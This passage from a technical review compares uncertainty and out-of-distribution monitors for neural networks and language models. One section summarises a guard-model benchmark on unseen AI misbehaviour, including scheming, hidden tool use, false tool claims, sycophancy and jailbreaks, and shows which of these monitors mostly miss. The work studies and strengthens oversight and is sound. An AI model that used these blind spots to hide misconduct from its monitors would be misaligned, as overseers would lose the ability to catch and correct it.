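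On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, TCUQ's AUPRC for detecting accuracy drops rose from 0.28 at the mildest severity to 0.80 at the strongest, where a deep ensemble reached 0.70. On TinyImageNet it rose from 0.30 to 0.86. Lamaakal and colleagues also tested TCUQ on TinyImageNet with a much larger network, a ResNet-50, and it again did better than the plain network and the early-exit ensemble at every severity. This is some evidence that the method is not limited to tiny models, but it does not show how the method would behave on a transformer's features.

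In an ablation, removing the temporal signals lowered average AUPRC for accuracy drops from 0.54 to 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.58 to 0.49 on TinyImageNet. Without the running threshold, it was 0.50 and 0.54. However, the average of $-\ln p$ for the correct class also changed, from 0.449 without temporal signals to 0.428 with them on CIFAR-10. That quantity depends only on the network's output probabilities, which the monitor is not supposed to change. The variants must therefore differ in more than the monitor, so the ablation cannot show how much the temporal signals contribute.

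### Figures that disagree

Several results appear in the paper with more than one value.

| Quantity | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| AUPRC for accuracy drops, digits | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| AUPRC, CIFAR-10 at the strongest severity | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Program storage saved against the early-exit ensemble, larger chip | 29%, elsewhere 50–52% | 33–34%, from the listed sizes |
| Peak working memory of that ensemble relative to TCUQ | 1.6–2.1 times | 1.1 times, from the listed sizes |
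| Time per CIFAR-10 image, larger chip | 59.5 ms | 8.9 ms |
| Time per keyword clip, smaller chip | 169 ms | 48 ms |

The second set of timings also shows TCUQ running faster than the plain network on the smaller chip, at 48 milliseconds against 53, and using less energy. This is hard to explain, because TCUQ performs the same forward pass plus some additional arithmetic. The first set is more plausible, with TCUQ adding 1.2 milliseconds to a 58.3-millisecond pass on the larger chip and using about 2.5 kilobytes of additional working memory. Whatever the exact savings, the formulas alone make it believable that the monitor adds little overhead.

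More seriously, the main text describes the accuracy-drop test as a test of $r_t$, but the detailed recipe in an appendix raises an alarm when the average maximum probability over the last 100 inputs falls below a threshold. If the experiments followed the appendix, the AUPRC figures do not measure how well the temporal signals work.

The preprint *QUTE* (2024) contains the same baseline values as TCUQ for accuracy drops, failure detection and calibration, down to the standard deviations of the calibration scores. Its TinyImageNet results for removing early-exit assistance also match TCUQ's results for removing temporal-assistance exits, including the two average $-\ln p$ values, 3.813 ± 0.105 and 4.743 ± 0.111. Independent runs would be very unlikely to agree so closely. These figures should not count as separate evidence for TCUQ until someone reproduces them.

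On corrupted CIFAR-10, TCUQ's results across severity levels, reported in its appendix, average 0.542, and QUTE's average 0.544. Even taken at face value, these averages make it hard to conclude that comparing successive inputs improves on QUTE, the earlier method.

### The proposal for transformers

An appendix to TCUQ describes how to adapt the method to a transformer, but Lamaakal and colleagues report no experiments with this version. The monitor would still use the model's output distribution, and its feature vector would be a pooled token, either [CLS] or the mean of the token vectors. For text or speech, it would process the stream in sliding chunks and check whether the label persists from one chunk to the next. Suggested uses include recognising a user's intent, moderating toxic text and spotting keywords. When the score is high, the device could wait for more context or send the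 case to a larger model elsewhere.

Storage is no obstacle for a classifier. With 10 classes, a feature vector compressed to 32 numbers and one byte for each number, 16 steps take

$$16\times(10+32)=672\text{ bytes}.$$

For a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the same calculation gives $16\times128{,}032$ bytes, or about 2 megabytes. This is negligible compared with the gigabytes of weights in most such models, but it is four times the working memory of the larger microcontroller in the experiments. One byte per probability is also too coarse for a vocabulary this large. If the largest probability is 0.5, the smallest step is about 0.002, so nearly every token's probability rounds to zero.

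A better option is to store only the most likely tokens. Storing 20 tokens takes 100 bytes per step, with three bytes for each token's ID and two for its probability. Together with the features, 16 steps need about 2.1 kilobytes. To compute a divergence, the monitor can look up the stored tokens in the current distribution, which is still complete, and merge all other tokens into one "other" class on both sides. Merging never increases the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so the result is a lower bound on the full divergence.

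For a generator, a bigger problem than storage is that consecutive distributions can differ sharply even when the model predicts well. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris". One token later, it puts most of it on a full stop or a comma. These two distributions hardly overlap, so their divergence is close to its maximum of 0.693. Label persistence is also meaningless, because fluent text seldom has the same token twice in a row. The proposal makes sense for classifiers over chunks of text, but not for token-by-token generation.

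### When a change suggests an error

The argument for TCUQ depends on the right answer changing slowly, but in the paper's own test streams it doesn't. These streams consist of ordinary test images followed by corrupted ones, and neighbouring images in such a dataset are unrelated. With ten equally common classes in random order, two successive images share a class only 10% of the time. Even a perfect classifier would have an average label persistence of 0.1, and the monitor would treat nearly every correct answer as unstable.

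Corrupting the inputs can lower the divergence between successive outputs, even though corruption is supposed to raise it. This can happen because, on unrelated inputs, confident predictions disagree more strongly than uncertain ones. For example, if two ten-class outputs have different top classes, and each gives its top class 0.91 and every other class 0.01, their Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.58. If both images are then blurred until each output gives its top class 0.37 and every other class 0.07, the divergence falls to 0.11.

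A logistic formula can adapt to this by giving divergence a negative weight, but that weight would be wrong for video, where a sudden divergence between neighbouring frames is suspicious. The order of the examples in the fitting set therefore matters as well as their content, and a monitor fitted on shuffled images should not be used on video from a camera.

The method is best suited to video from a slow-moving camera. It is equally suited to audio cut into overlapping windows, because a spoken word lasts through several of them. Even in these streams, a cut to another scene or the start of a new word should change the label, and the monitor will briefly flag that correct change as instability.

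Comparing overlapping chunks of text can work if the label describes something that persists, such as the topic of a call or the language of a document. If chunks are 128 tokens long and start 32 tokens apart, the current chunk shares 75% of its text with the previous one, 50% with the one before that, and nothing with the one four steps back. The overlap partly guarantees high feature similarity at the first lag, so the monitor should use a separate baseline of normal similarity for each lag. The model also processes each token four times, which offsets some of the computation saved by a single-pass method.

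Comparing successive inputs is poorly suited to chatbot requests from different users or to uploaded photographs, because one request provides no information about the right answer to the next.

Temporal signals are poor at detecting steady errors on every kind of stream. A model may misclassify the same road sign in thirty consecutive video frames. Divergence is then near zero, features are stable and the label persists, so all three signals make the wrong answer look reliable. In the extreme case, a damaged model that gives every input the same label would score perfectly on persistence.

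Averaging over a stream avoids much of this because it does not require neighbouring inputs to be related. If maximum probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 across independent inputs, the average over 100 of them has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a fall of 0.03 in the average stands out. The average can be used to detect that something has changed, but not to identify which answers are wrong.

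### What a running threshold controls

Lamaakal and colleagues describe their threshold as a form of conformal calibration. Ordinary conformal prediction computes a score for the true label of each labelled example, takes the 90th percentile of those scores, and gives each new input the set of all labels that score below that value. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the examples, that set contains the true label at least 90% of the time.

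TCUQ's score $r_t$ does not involve the true label, so its percentile has no such link to errors. The percentile sets the abstention rate at about 10% of inputs. If the model errs on 1% of inputs, the device still abstains on 10%, and at least nine in ten of those abstentions discard a correct answer. The paper's "risk control" measure also compares the share of scores above the threshold with the target, without checking whether the rejected answers were wrong.

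A lasting shift shows the problem more clearly. Suppose the stream has 1,000 normal inputs, then a lens gets dirty, and every later input scores higher than every normal one. Ignoring the budget, the device refuses the first 111 dirty inputs because they all land in the top 10%. After 1,000 dirty inputs, the top 10% of the whole history covers only a fifth of them. After 9,000, it covers 11%, and the device answers almost nine times out of ten even though the lens is still dirty. A percentile that gives less weight to old scores would reach that rate sooner.

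The abstention budget has a similar effect within a burst. In Guérin and colleagues' brightest test, a network's accuracy fell to 37.9%. If the device can refuse only 15% of inputs, 55% of its remaining answers are wrong even if every refusal removes an error. A budget makes sense when a person must review each refusal, but exhausting it should trigger an alarm. The paper refers to an appendix for the controller that enforces the budget, but that appendix covers the number of training exits.

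One remedy is to keep two thresholds. The running threshold determines which inputs to refuse. The other is fixed at the 90th percentile of scores from a period that someone has checked, and a separate alarm sounds if far more than 10% of inputs exceed it. In the example above, that share would jump to 100% and stay there.

The frozen threshold's reliability depends on its reference period. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) had no clean period to use, because language models' performance declined from the first turn of a conversation and the detectors' baseline therefore included the decline. With false alarms held to 5%, the best detector caught only 6.7% of the target changes. Even after the researchers removed this background decline, thresholds chosen on one model failed on two others. A label-free rule raised an alarm in 11 of 18 deteriorating conversations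 with Llama-3 70B, but also in 6 of 12 stable ones.

### Betting on the entropy of a vision transformer

An alarm for the whole stream must account for repeated checking. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied 20 times to independent data, has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect in systems where one language model grades another's answers. On two datasets, a rolling z-test, which checks whether a recent average is unusually far from the norm, raised alarms in 75% and 67% of streams with no drift. A sequential test designed for continuous checking did so in about 3%.

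Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, apply a sequential test to output entropy. They first record the entropies of ordinary, unlabelled images. For each new image, $u_t$ is the share of those recorded entropies that are no higher than the new one. If nothing has changed, $u_t$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The monitor starts with imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on whether $u_t$ will be above or below 0.5:

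$$M_t=M_{t-1}\bigl(1+\varepsilon_t(u_t-0.5)\bigr).$$

The monitor must set the bet $\varepsilon_t$, between −2 and 2, before it receives $u_t$. Without a shift, the wealth's average multiplier is 1 whatever the bet, so the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however long the stream runs. A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one.

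Suppose the bet stays at 1 and each image's entropy is higher than 90% of the recorded entropies. Each image then multiplies the wealth by 1.4, so the wealth passes 100 at the 14th image. The real monitor adjusts the size and direction of its bets based on earlier results.

Bar and colleagues ran this test on a vision transformer with ImageNet photographs. The bet stayed near zero on ordinary images and rose at once on corrupted ones. They plotted the wealth itself for a different model, a ResNet-50, where it reached about $10^{200}$ under slight brightening. They also used the test to adjust the transformer's normalisation layers as it ran, which raised its average accuracy on the strongest corruptions from 51.7% to 67.4%. Only the adjustment requires a backward pass.

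Compared with TCUQ, the betting test has a real guarantee and needs neither labels nor special training. However, it detects only that entropy has changed, and the change may be harmless. Even the strongest brightening only lowered the transformer's accuracy from 84.5% to 75.9%. Bar and colleagues note that a new mix of classes can also set off the test. Because the test uses only the average of $u_t$, it misses a shift that makes half the outputs sharper and half flatter by the same amount.

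The guarantee also assumes that past inputs do not help predict whether the next entropy will be high. Video breaks this assumption because a difficult but familiar scene may keep $u_t$ near 0.9 for hundreds of frames. In the example above, 14 such frames, about half a second of video, are enough to cause a false alarm. The betting test is therefore better suited to unrelated inputs, where TCUQ fails, than to the continuous streams for which TCUQ makes sense. One could run the test only on frames far enough apart to be nearly independent, but the alarm would come later.

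### Testing for more errors without labels

An operator usually cares whether errors have increased. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) tests this directly, but it needs the true label of each test input. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true errors with estimates. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues simplify the estimate to one minus the maximum predicted probability, which needs no additional trained component.

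Their method flags every answer whose confidence is below a threshold, then uses a simple piece of counting. Some flagged answers are right and some wrong answers go unflagged, so

$$\text{error rate}=\text{flagged}-\text{flagged but right}+\text{wrong but unflagged}.$$

Only the first term can be measured in an unlabelled stream. Schirmer and colleagues estimate the second from 1,000 labelled examples of ordinary data and assume that it rises during operation by no more than the third term. The error rate is then at least the share of flagged answers in the stream minus the share of answers on ordinary data that are flagged but right.

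Suppose the model normally gets 15% of its answers wrong and also flags some correct answers, which make up 8% of all answers. The operator tolerates an error rate of 20%. If the flagged share of the stream reaches 35%, the error rate must be at least 27% (35% minus 8%), and the alarm sounds as soon as there are enough data to rule out chance.

The researchers tested the monitor on a vision transformer that several methods were adjusting during use. It raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet photographs and raised one within 25 steps under the strongest noise. It also detected a model that had collapsed into giving every image the same label. However, the assumption behind the false-alarm guarantee failed throughout the stream for a frozen model under the strongest noise, presumably because the noise made the model uncertain about many correct answers. An alarm would still have been correct,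 since errors had increased, but the guarantee no longer applied. A frozen model is the usual case for a monitor that leaves the network unmodified.

The test is also slow to detect a change because it tracks the average error rate since the start. After 1,000 steps at a 15% error rate, a jump to 50% takes 167 more steps to raise the average above 20%, even without a margin for chance variation. Restarting the test at intervals would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

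### Calibration that uses labels

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, obtain a stronger guarantee by using the true label after each prediction. Their method produces a set of possible labels and adjusts how strict it is:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and a lower $\alpha_t$ gives a larger set. With a target $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one prediction in ten is a miss. The long-run error rate therefore approaches the target however the data change, although the sets may become too large to be useful.

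Without labels, $\mathrm{err}_t$ could instead record whether the device abstained. The same update would then steer the abstention rate to 10% just as reliably, but it would no longer depend on the device's errors. As a compromise, *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) enlarges the sets when the model's entropy rises, but this gives up the statistical guarantee.

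Some applications, such as forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand, get true labels automatically, but a camera or a moderation system gets them only if someone checks. An operator could have people check a random sample of inputs and update the threshold only on those. That would tie the threshold to errors again, but if people check one input in fifty, it will take about fifty times as long to react.

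## How the signals hold up on encoders and on decoders

Most researchers test a new signal on models and datasets they choose themselves, so results for different signals are hard to compare. In some studies that apply several signals to the same model and task, the best signal depends on the architecture, the training and the kind of failure. Signals that work well on encoders often do much worse on decoders.

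### Text encoders

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared error detectors in 2022 using the encoder ELECTRA. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, which adds up the errors left among the accepted answers as the monitor's threshold moves. Lower values are better, but values are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Maximum probability | Mahalanobis distance | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
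|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 22.3 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 13.0 |
| Film sentiment | 17.9 | 13.1 | 14.0 | 12.1 |
| Grammaticality | 49.5 | 41.7 | 43.0 | 43.7 |
| Names, per token | 6.1 | 10.3 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Names, per sentence | 18.8 | 17.1 | 15.8 | 13.9 |

On the three tasks with one label per text, the distance beat maximum probability and roughly matched the two methods that need many times the computation. It did worse than maximum probability at judging single tokens in named-entity recognition, where the model labels each word as part of a person's name, a place and so on. This is plausibly because most words belong to the class "not a name", which covers everything from verbs to commas, so a single mean describes it badly.

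The practical difference is smaller than the gap between the areas. ELECTRA was right on 88.4% of the paraphrase examples. If a person labels the 20% of examples with the highest uncertainty scores, accuracy rises to about 94.7% with maximum probability and 95.2% with a variant of the distance method that also constrains the classification layer during training. Training with a penalty on confident mistakes can also close part of the gap. It lowered the area for maximum probability from 22.3 to 14.6 on paraphrases, but raised it from 49.5 to 57.0 on grammaticality.

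*Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022) tested models on unfamiliar text in three languages. The English models classified voice commands and then received commands outside the known classes. The Danish models found names in news articles and then in tweets. The Finnish models labelled parts of speech and were tested on hospital records, forum posts, tweets and poetry.

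One of their models was a BERT with a density model fitted to its features. Maximum probability was its best score for detecting the unfamiliar text in all three languages, ahead of the feature density, with an AUROC of 0.88 in English, 0.86 in Danish and 0.61 in Finnish. Podolskiy and colleagues had found the opposite on voice commands from the same collection. The covariance matrices may explain the difference. Podolskiy and colleagues used one matrix for all classes, while the density method normally fits one per class, and about 100 examples per class are too few to estimate a matrix in 768 dimensions.

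Ulmer and colleagues also measured how well uncertainty tracked the model's loss on each token, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. For the same kind of BERT, the correlation fell from 0.56 on Danish news to 0.25 on tweets, compared with a drop from 0.50 to 0.47 for an LSTM, an older kind of network trained from scratch. More training data made the pretrained models better at distinguishing tweets from news, but the correlation with loss on tweets was highest for the models trained on the least data. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that further fine-tuning makes a model lose features that would have raised its uncertainty. An operator who tests only whether a monitor detects unfamiliar text could therefore miss a decline in how well it detects errors on that text.

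In later comparisons on text encoders, too, no single family of scores is consistently best. Scores based on stored feature statistics nearly always beat BLOOD's smoothness score, while in *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* plain maximum probability beat energy.

### What fine-tuning keeps and discards

Fine-tuning reinforces features that separate the known classes but does nothing to preserve the others. This makes a distance score better at detecting unfamiliar inputs that lack the features of every known class, but worse at detecting those that share them.

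Suppose a classifier of phone requests has three features: one for messages, one for payments and one for everything else. After fine-tuning, requests to send a text lie near (1, 0, 0) and requests to pay someone lie near (0, 1, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean then averages 3 for requests from these two classes. A request to read a text belongs to a class missing from the training data, but it shares most of its vocabulary with requests to send one, so it might land at (0.95, 0.05, 0.1). Its squared distance would be 1.5, lower than the average for the classes the model was trained on. A question about a recipe activates neither the message feature nor the payment feature strongly, and if it lands at (0.2, 0.1, 0.3), its squared distance is 74.

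The literature calls unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data "near" OOD and unrelated ones "far" OOD. Ulmer and colleagues found the distinction hard to apply to language, where an unfamiliar text may differ in dialect, genre or the author's background. For example, they tested a BERT that labels parts of speech in Finnish, and its accuracy fell only from 0.87 to 0.81 on the unfamiliar texts. Poetry and hospital records are easy for a reader to tell apart, but both contain nouns and verbs, so a model can label parts of speech without representing the topic. A change of topic is therefore easy to detect only if representing topics helps the model with its task.

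### Vision transformers

Distance has a clearer lead on vision transformers. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the plain and relative Mahalanobis distances are the best methods for these models' features on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. The largest set of results comes from *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), which tested 44 image classifiers, 28 of them transformers, on five OOD datasets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, maximum probability also accepted an average of about 51% of OOD images on the transformers, compared with 46% for energy, 48% for the nearest-neighbour distance and 40% for the Mahalanobis distance.

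Scaling every feature vector to length 1 before computing the Mahalanobis distance lowered the share to 34%. In many models, the lengths of feature vectors vary far more than they would under the normal distributions that the plain distance assumes. The distance then tends to rise with vector length, whether or not the input is familiar. Blank or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so they can pass as familiar. For a vision transformer based on CLIP, the plain distance failed on 14 of 17 simple synthetic patterns, and the normalised version failed on none.

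Pretraining matters about as much as the choice of score. The table compares models trained only on ImageNet's thousand classes with models first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. It gives the percentage of OOD images that passed.

| Model | ImageNet-21k first | Maximum probability | Energy | Mahalanobis | Normalised Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3, small | No | 56.9 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 46.5 |
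| DeiT3, small | Yes | 60.5 | 53.3 | 50.2 | 42.4 |
| SwinV2, base | No | 62.4 | 66.2 | 47.9 | 40.1 |
| SwinV2, base | Yes | 43.4 | 35.5 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ViT, base | No | 64.3 | 59.6 | 49.6 | 48.0 |
| ViT, base | Yes | 46.5 | 33.7 | 25.7 | 28.3 |

The larger collection helped every score on two of the models and made little difference to the output scores on the third. Plain distance did worse than energy on one of the two pretrained models, SwinV2 and ViT, and better on the other. Müller and Hein found that the ViT's feature lengths were already close to what the normal distribution predicts, which explains why normalising them did not help.

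Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, saw only a mild benefit from larger pretraining sets. For their DeiT3 models, the share of OOD images that maximum logit failed to flag was 59.2% without ImageNet-21k and 64.3% with it. For Müller and Hein's base-sized DeiT3, the share fell from 64.4% to 52.0%. Nominally similar checkpoints can evidently behave quite differently. Classification accuracy does not predict which will be easier to monitor, since Janiak and colleagues found that models more than ten percentage points apart in accuracy could be equally good at detection.

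They propose a check that needs only in-distribution images. It multiplies the number of directions in which neighbouring features vary by how steeply variance falls off within classes. Across models, a lower product correlated with better Mahalanobis detection. They also found that subtracting a background distance helped most on models not fine-tuned on ImageNet. It brought some of these models level with their fine-tuned counterparts, so fine-tuning is not the only way to get features that suit a distance score.

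Pretraining also makes the term "out of distribution" less meaningful. One of the five outside datasets, SSB-hard, takes its unknown classes from ImageNet-21k, so a model pretrained on that collection may have learned those classes before fine-tuning, even though they are not among its labels.

### What counts as unfamiliar to a decoder

Deciding whether an input is out of distribution is much harder for a large decoder, because it has no list of classes and its training text is vast and usually unpublished. Even a complete copy of that text would not settle whether a prompt is familiar, since the exact sentence may be new even though its topic, words and required skill are all common.

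Unfamiliarity also predicts mistakes poorly. "When was this botanist born?" is a very common kind of question, but if the botanist is obscure, the training data may give the year once or never, and the model may answer with a plausible wrong one. "Add 17 and 25 and write the answer in Roman numerals, backwards" is a very odd request, but a good model will correctly reply "IILX". A distance score would probably flag the second prompt but not the first.

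Earlier tests of distance scores fit this. On familiar BBC articles, the relative Mahalanobis distance was nearly useless for judging summaries, and TV Score correlated only weakly with correct answers in mathematics. Token probability comes closer to measuring correctness, but *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) notes that models can give high probability to fluent text that is wrong. It therefore uses log-probabilities only as inputs to a separate estimate of success.

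### One score on three tasks

The nine-model test of RAUQ in 2025 allows a comparison across question answering, summarisation and translation. Its measure, the prediction rejection ratio, starts from a curve of the average quality of the remaining answers as the monitor rejects more of them. With $A$ for the area under that curve, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives the formula

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{score}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}}-A_{\text{random}}}.$$

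Suppose three of four answers are right and the monitor rejects up to two. The average quality is 0.75 before any rejection. A perfect monitor rejects the wrong answer first, so its averages are 0.75, 1 and 1. A monitor that rejects a right answer first and the wrong one second gets 0.75, 0.67 and 1. Random rejection leaves the expected quality at 0.75. The mean heights of the three curves are 0.917, 0.806 and 0.75. The imperfect monitor gains 0.056 over random rejection and the perfect one gains 0.167, so the imperfect monitor's ratio is about 0.33, meaning it achieves a third of the possible improvement.

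In the RAUQ results for Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, mean token entropy achieved nearly half of the possible improvement on questions and translations, but only 14% on summaries. RAUQ and semantic entropy both reached 15% on summaries, and gpt-oss-20b showed the same pattern. The results therefore depended far more on the task than on which of these scores was used.

Free choice of wording makes averaged token scores less reliable, and averaging dilutes the effect of a few bad tokens. Both problems are probably worst in summaries, because short answers and translations leave less freedom. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that Attention Score did well only on summaries, so an operator has little reason to expect a score chosen on question answering to work for a summariser.

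### MOOD: failures outside a guard model's training

Some failures are unsafe behaviour by the assistant rather than factual mistakes. Developers often run a guard model, a classifier that estimates the probability that a conversation is unsafe. Guard models are hard to test on new kinds of failure because existing ones were trained on huge safety datasets, and the next version may be trained on the contents of any benchmark.

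*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by restricting the training data. Its benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), includes 85,164 conversations for training a guard model, which leave out seven kinds of failure that appear in the tests. A second model searched samples of the training data for those failures. It usually flagged less than 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives. The test failures are out of distribution relative to the guard's safety training. The base model's pre-training data may still have described such behaviour, but Feng and colleagues argue that a model mostly learns what counts as unsafe after pre-training.

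They combined the guard's score with an OOD score:

$$S = S_{\text{guard}} + \lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}.$$

MOOD uses the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so held-out failures did not influence the choice. One OOD score is the perplexity of the conversation under a language model fine-tuned on safe conversations. The other is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's last-token features from those of safe conversations. Neither score uses the monitored assistant's hidden states, and the guard has a trained classifier head, so MOOD tests the signals as additions to a separate monitor. The distance can be computed from the guard's normal pass, but perplexity requires another model.

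The table shows the percentage of failures caught by monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, with the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The first row covers unsafe conversations like those in the training data. Feng and colleagues include these conversations in their averages, so the averages quoted after the table do too.

| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With distance | With both |
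|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| False claims about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
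| Average of the seven new failures | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

Among the new failures, both scores helped most on the types that the guard already caught fairly often. On tool deception and insecure code, every combination missed more than 90% of failures. Perplexity works on sycophancy because flattering words appear throughout the reply, but a false claim about a tool changes only a few tokens in a long conversation. An ensemble of five guard models did no better than one, averaging 37.1%, because its members' scores were highly correlated.

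The guard with distance flagged 98.4% of MOOD's harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Distance alone can therefore trigger a flag when the guard's representation of a conversation is unusual enough, so an overly strict threshold does not explain the score's weakness on insecure code. The guard's representations of insecure code must have been much more ordinary, as one would expect if its training had discarded the features that distinguish such code.

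If 2% of ordinary traffic were in Swahili, false alarms would rise from 1% of conversations to about 3%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data cut the false-alarm rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6% and left the average detection of failures at 44.8%. This fix needs little data, but it works only for harmless kinds of new input that someone has already noticed.

The improvement depended on fine-tuning. Features from the guard's last token, which its classifier head reads, gave the 44.8% average. The mean over all tokens gave 39.3%, and the last token of the original Gemma model gave 39.4%, hardly better than the guard alone. BERT's classifier head similarly reads the [CLS] token, so the result fits the finding that distance works well on fine-tuned encoders.

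The size of the gain depends on the threshold and the base model. At a 0.5% false-alarm rate, adding both scores raised the average only from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, distance alone raised it from 44.1% to 56.3%. The same table lists 43.1% for distance at the 1% threshold, while the main results list 44.8%, so small differences deserve little weight. With both scores, a monitor based on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 averaged 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard with no OOD score. On Gemma 2 27B, adding both scores raised the average by only 0.4 points.

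Feng and colleagues also tested whether more varied training would make OOD scores unnecessary. They found that broader safety data helps with some new failures but cannot be relied on for the rest. On the 9B model, a guard trained on all the other failure types detected 82% of scheming, while a set of guards each trained on one extra type together caught 58%. For jailbreaks, the same comparison showed a drop from 69% with the set of guards to 61% with the single guard.

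### Agents that act over many turns

An agent calls tools, reads the results and talks to a user over many turns, and a mistake in one turn can ruin everything after it. A monitor has to turn the token probabilities of each action into a score for the whole run. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) computed three standard scores for each action, then scored the run by the first turn, the last turn, the mean of all turns or the least confident turn. They tested five models on four sets of tasks.

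Of the 240 resulting AUROC values for predicting success, 91 were below 0.5. In 21 cases the whole 95% interval lay below 0.5, so for those combinations high confidence was a sign of failure. The table shows how much the result depended on the rule for combining turns, with the probability of the full action as the score in every column.

| Model and task | First turn | Mean | Least confident | Last turn |
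|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3, general tool use | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| MiniMax-M3, airline support | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, telecom support | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| gpt-4o-mini, telecom support | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.63 |

Some of these figures rest on very few cases, since gpt-4o-mini succeeded on only 12 telecom tasks and MiniMax-M3 failed on only 13 airline tasks. But the instability is too widespread for small samples to explain all of it. Even the best fixed rule on the three customer-support tasks, the probability of the last action, averaged only 0.53.

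Another approach uses one extra pass, in which the model reads the record of its own run and is asked whether the run succeeded. Taking the best result for each combination of model and task, the average AUROC was 0.69 for this self-assessment, 0.63 for token probabilities, and 0.71 for comparing the actions in three extra runs. Token probabilities scored lowest even though picking the best result favors them most, because they had the most variants to choose from. Self-assessment was also unreliable, with an AUROC on the airline tasks that ranged from 0.23 to 0.66 across models for one version of the question.

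*Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of open-weight models on long tasks, concludes that uncertainty early in a run cannot predict failure. Bouchard and Chauhan's results support this only in some settings. On general tool use, uncertainty at the first action predicted failure better than uncertainty at the last for both gpt-4o-mini and MiniMax-M3. The best turn to monitor probably depends on where a task tends to go wrong, and an operator would need labelled runs to find it.

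The best signal depends on the kind of error as well as its timing. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) uses a second model's single-pass outputs to assess agents whose own probabilities are unavailable. A one-word verdict from the second model worked best when the action was right or wrong as a whole, with an AUROC of 0.89 on one benchmark. For calls with many arguments, the probability that the second model gave to the agent's exact words was a better signal. When the risk was choosing the wrong tool, comparing the possible tools worked best.

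### Confidence after a change of style

A shift in the input can be deliberate. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested three decoders with about 7 to 8 billion parameters on classifying news articles as real or fake. Attackers had rewritten the fake articles in the style of CNN or *The New York Times* and the real ones in the style of tabloids, without changing the facts.

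On one dataset, Llama-3-8B got 86.9% of the original articles right, with a calibration error of 0.016. On four rewritten versions of the test set, its accuracy averaged about 49% and its calibration error 0.335. If nearly all of the calibration error on the rewritten articles is overconfidence, the model's average confidence fell only from about 0.87 to 0.82. A drop that small would be undetectable on a single article but might show up in an average over hundreds. The strongest attack pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from random guessing for all three models on all three datasets.

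Style had a large effect on calibration error. In a separate test, objective and neutral rewrites changed it by between −0.03 and +0.10, while sensational and emotional rewrites raised it by 0.22 to 0.40. GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites, so the gap may partly reflect how that model writes sensational articles. Singh and colleagues also cannot rule out that sensational rewrites would harm performance on any task. Asking the same models to name the topic of the rewritten articles would test this.

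The study measures calibration error, so it doesn't show whether confidence still tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones within the rewritten set. It also doesn't test a distance score. Such a score might flag a tabloid rewrite as unlike ordinary news, but it would probably miss a fake story in the style of CNN, which is designed to look familiar.

### Results by signal and architecture

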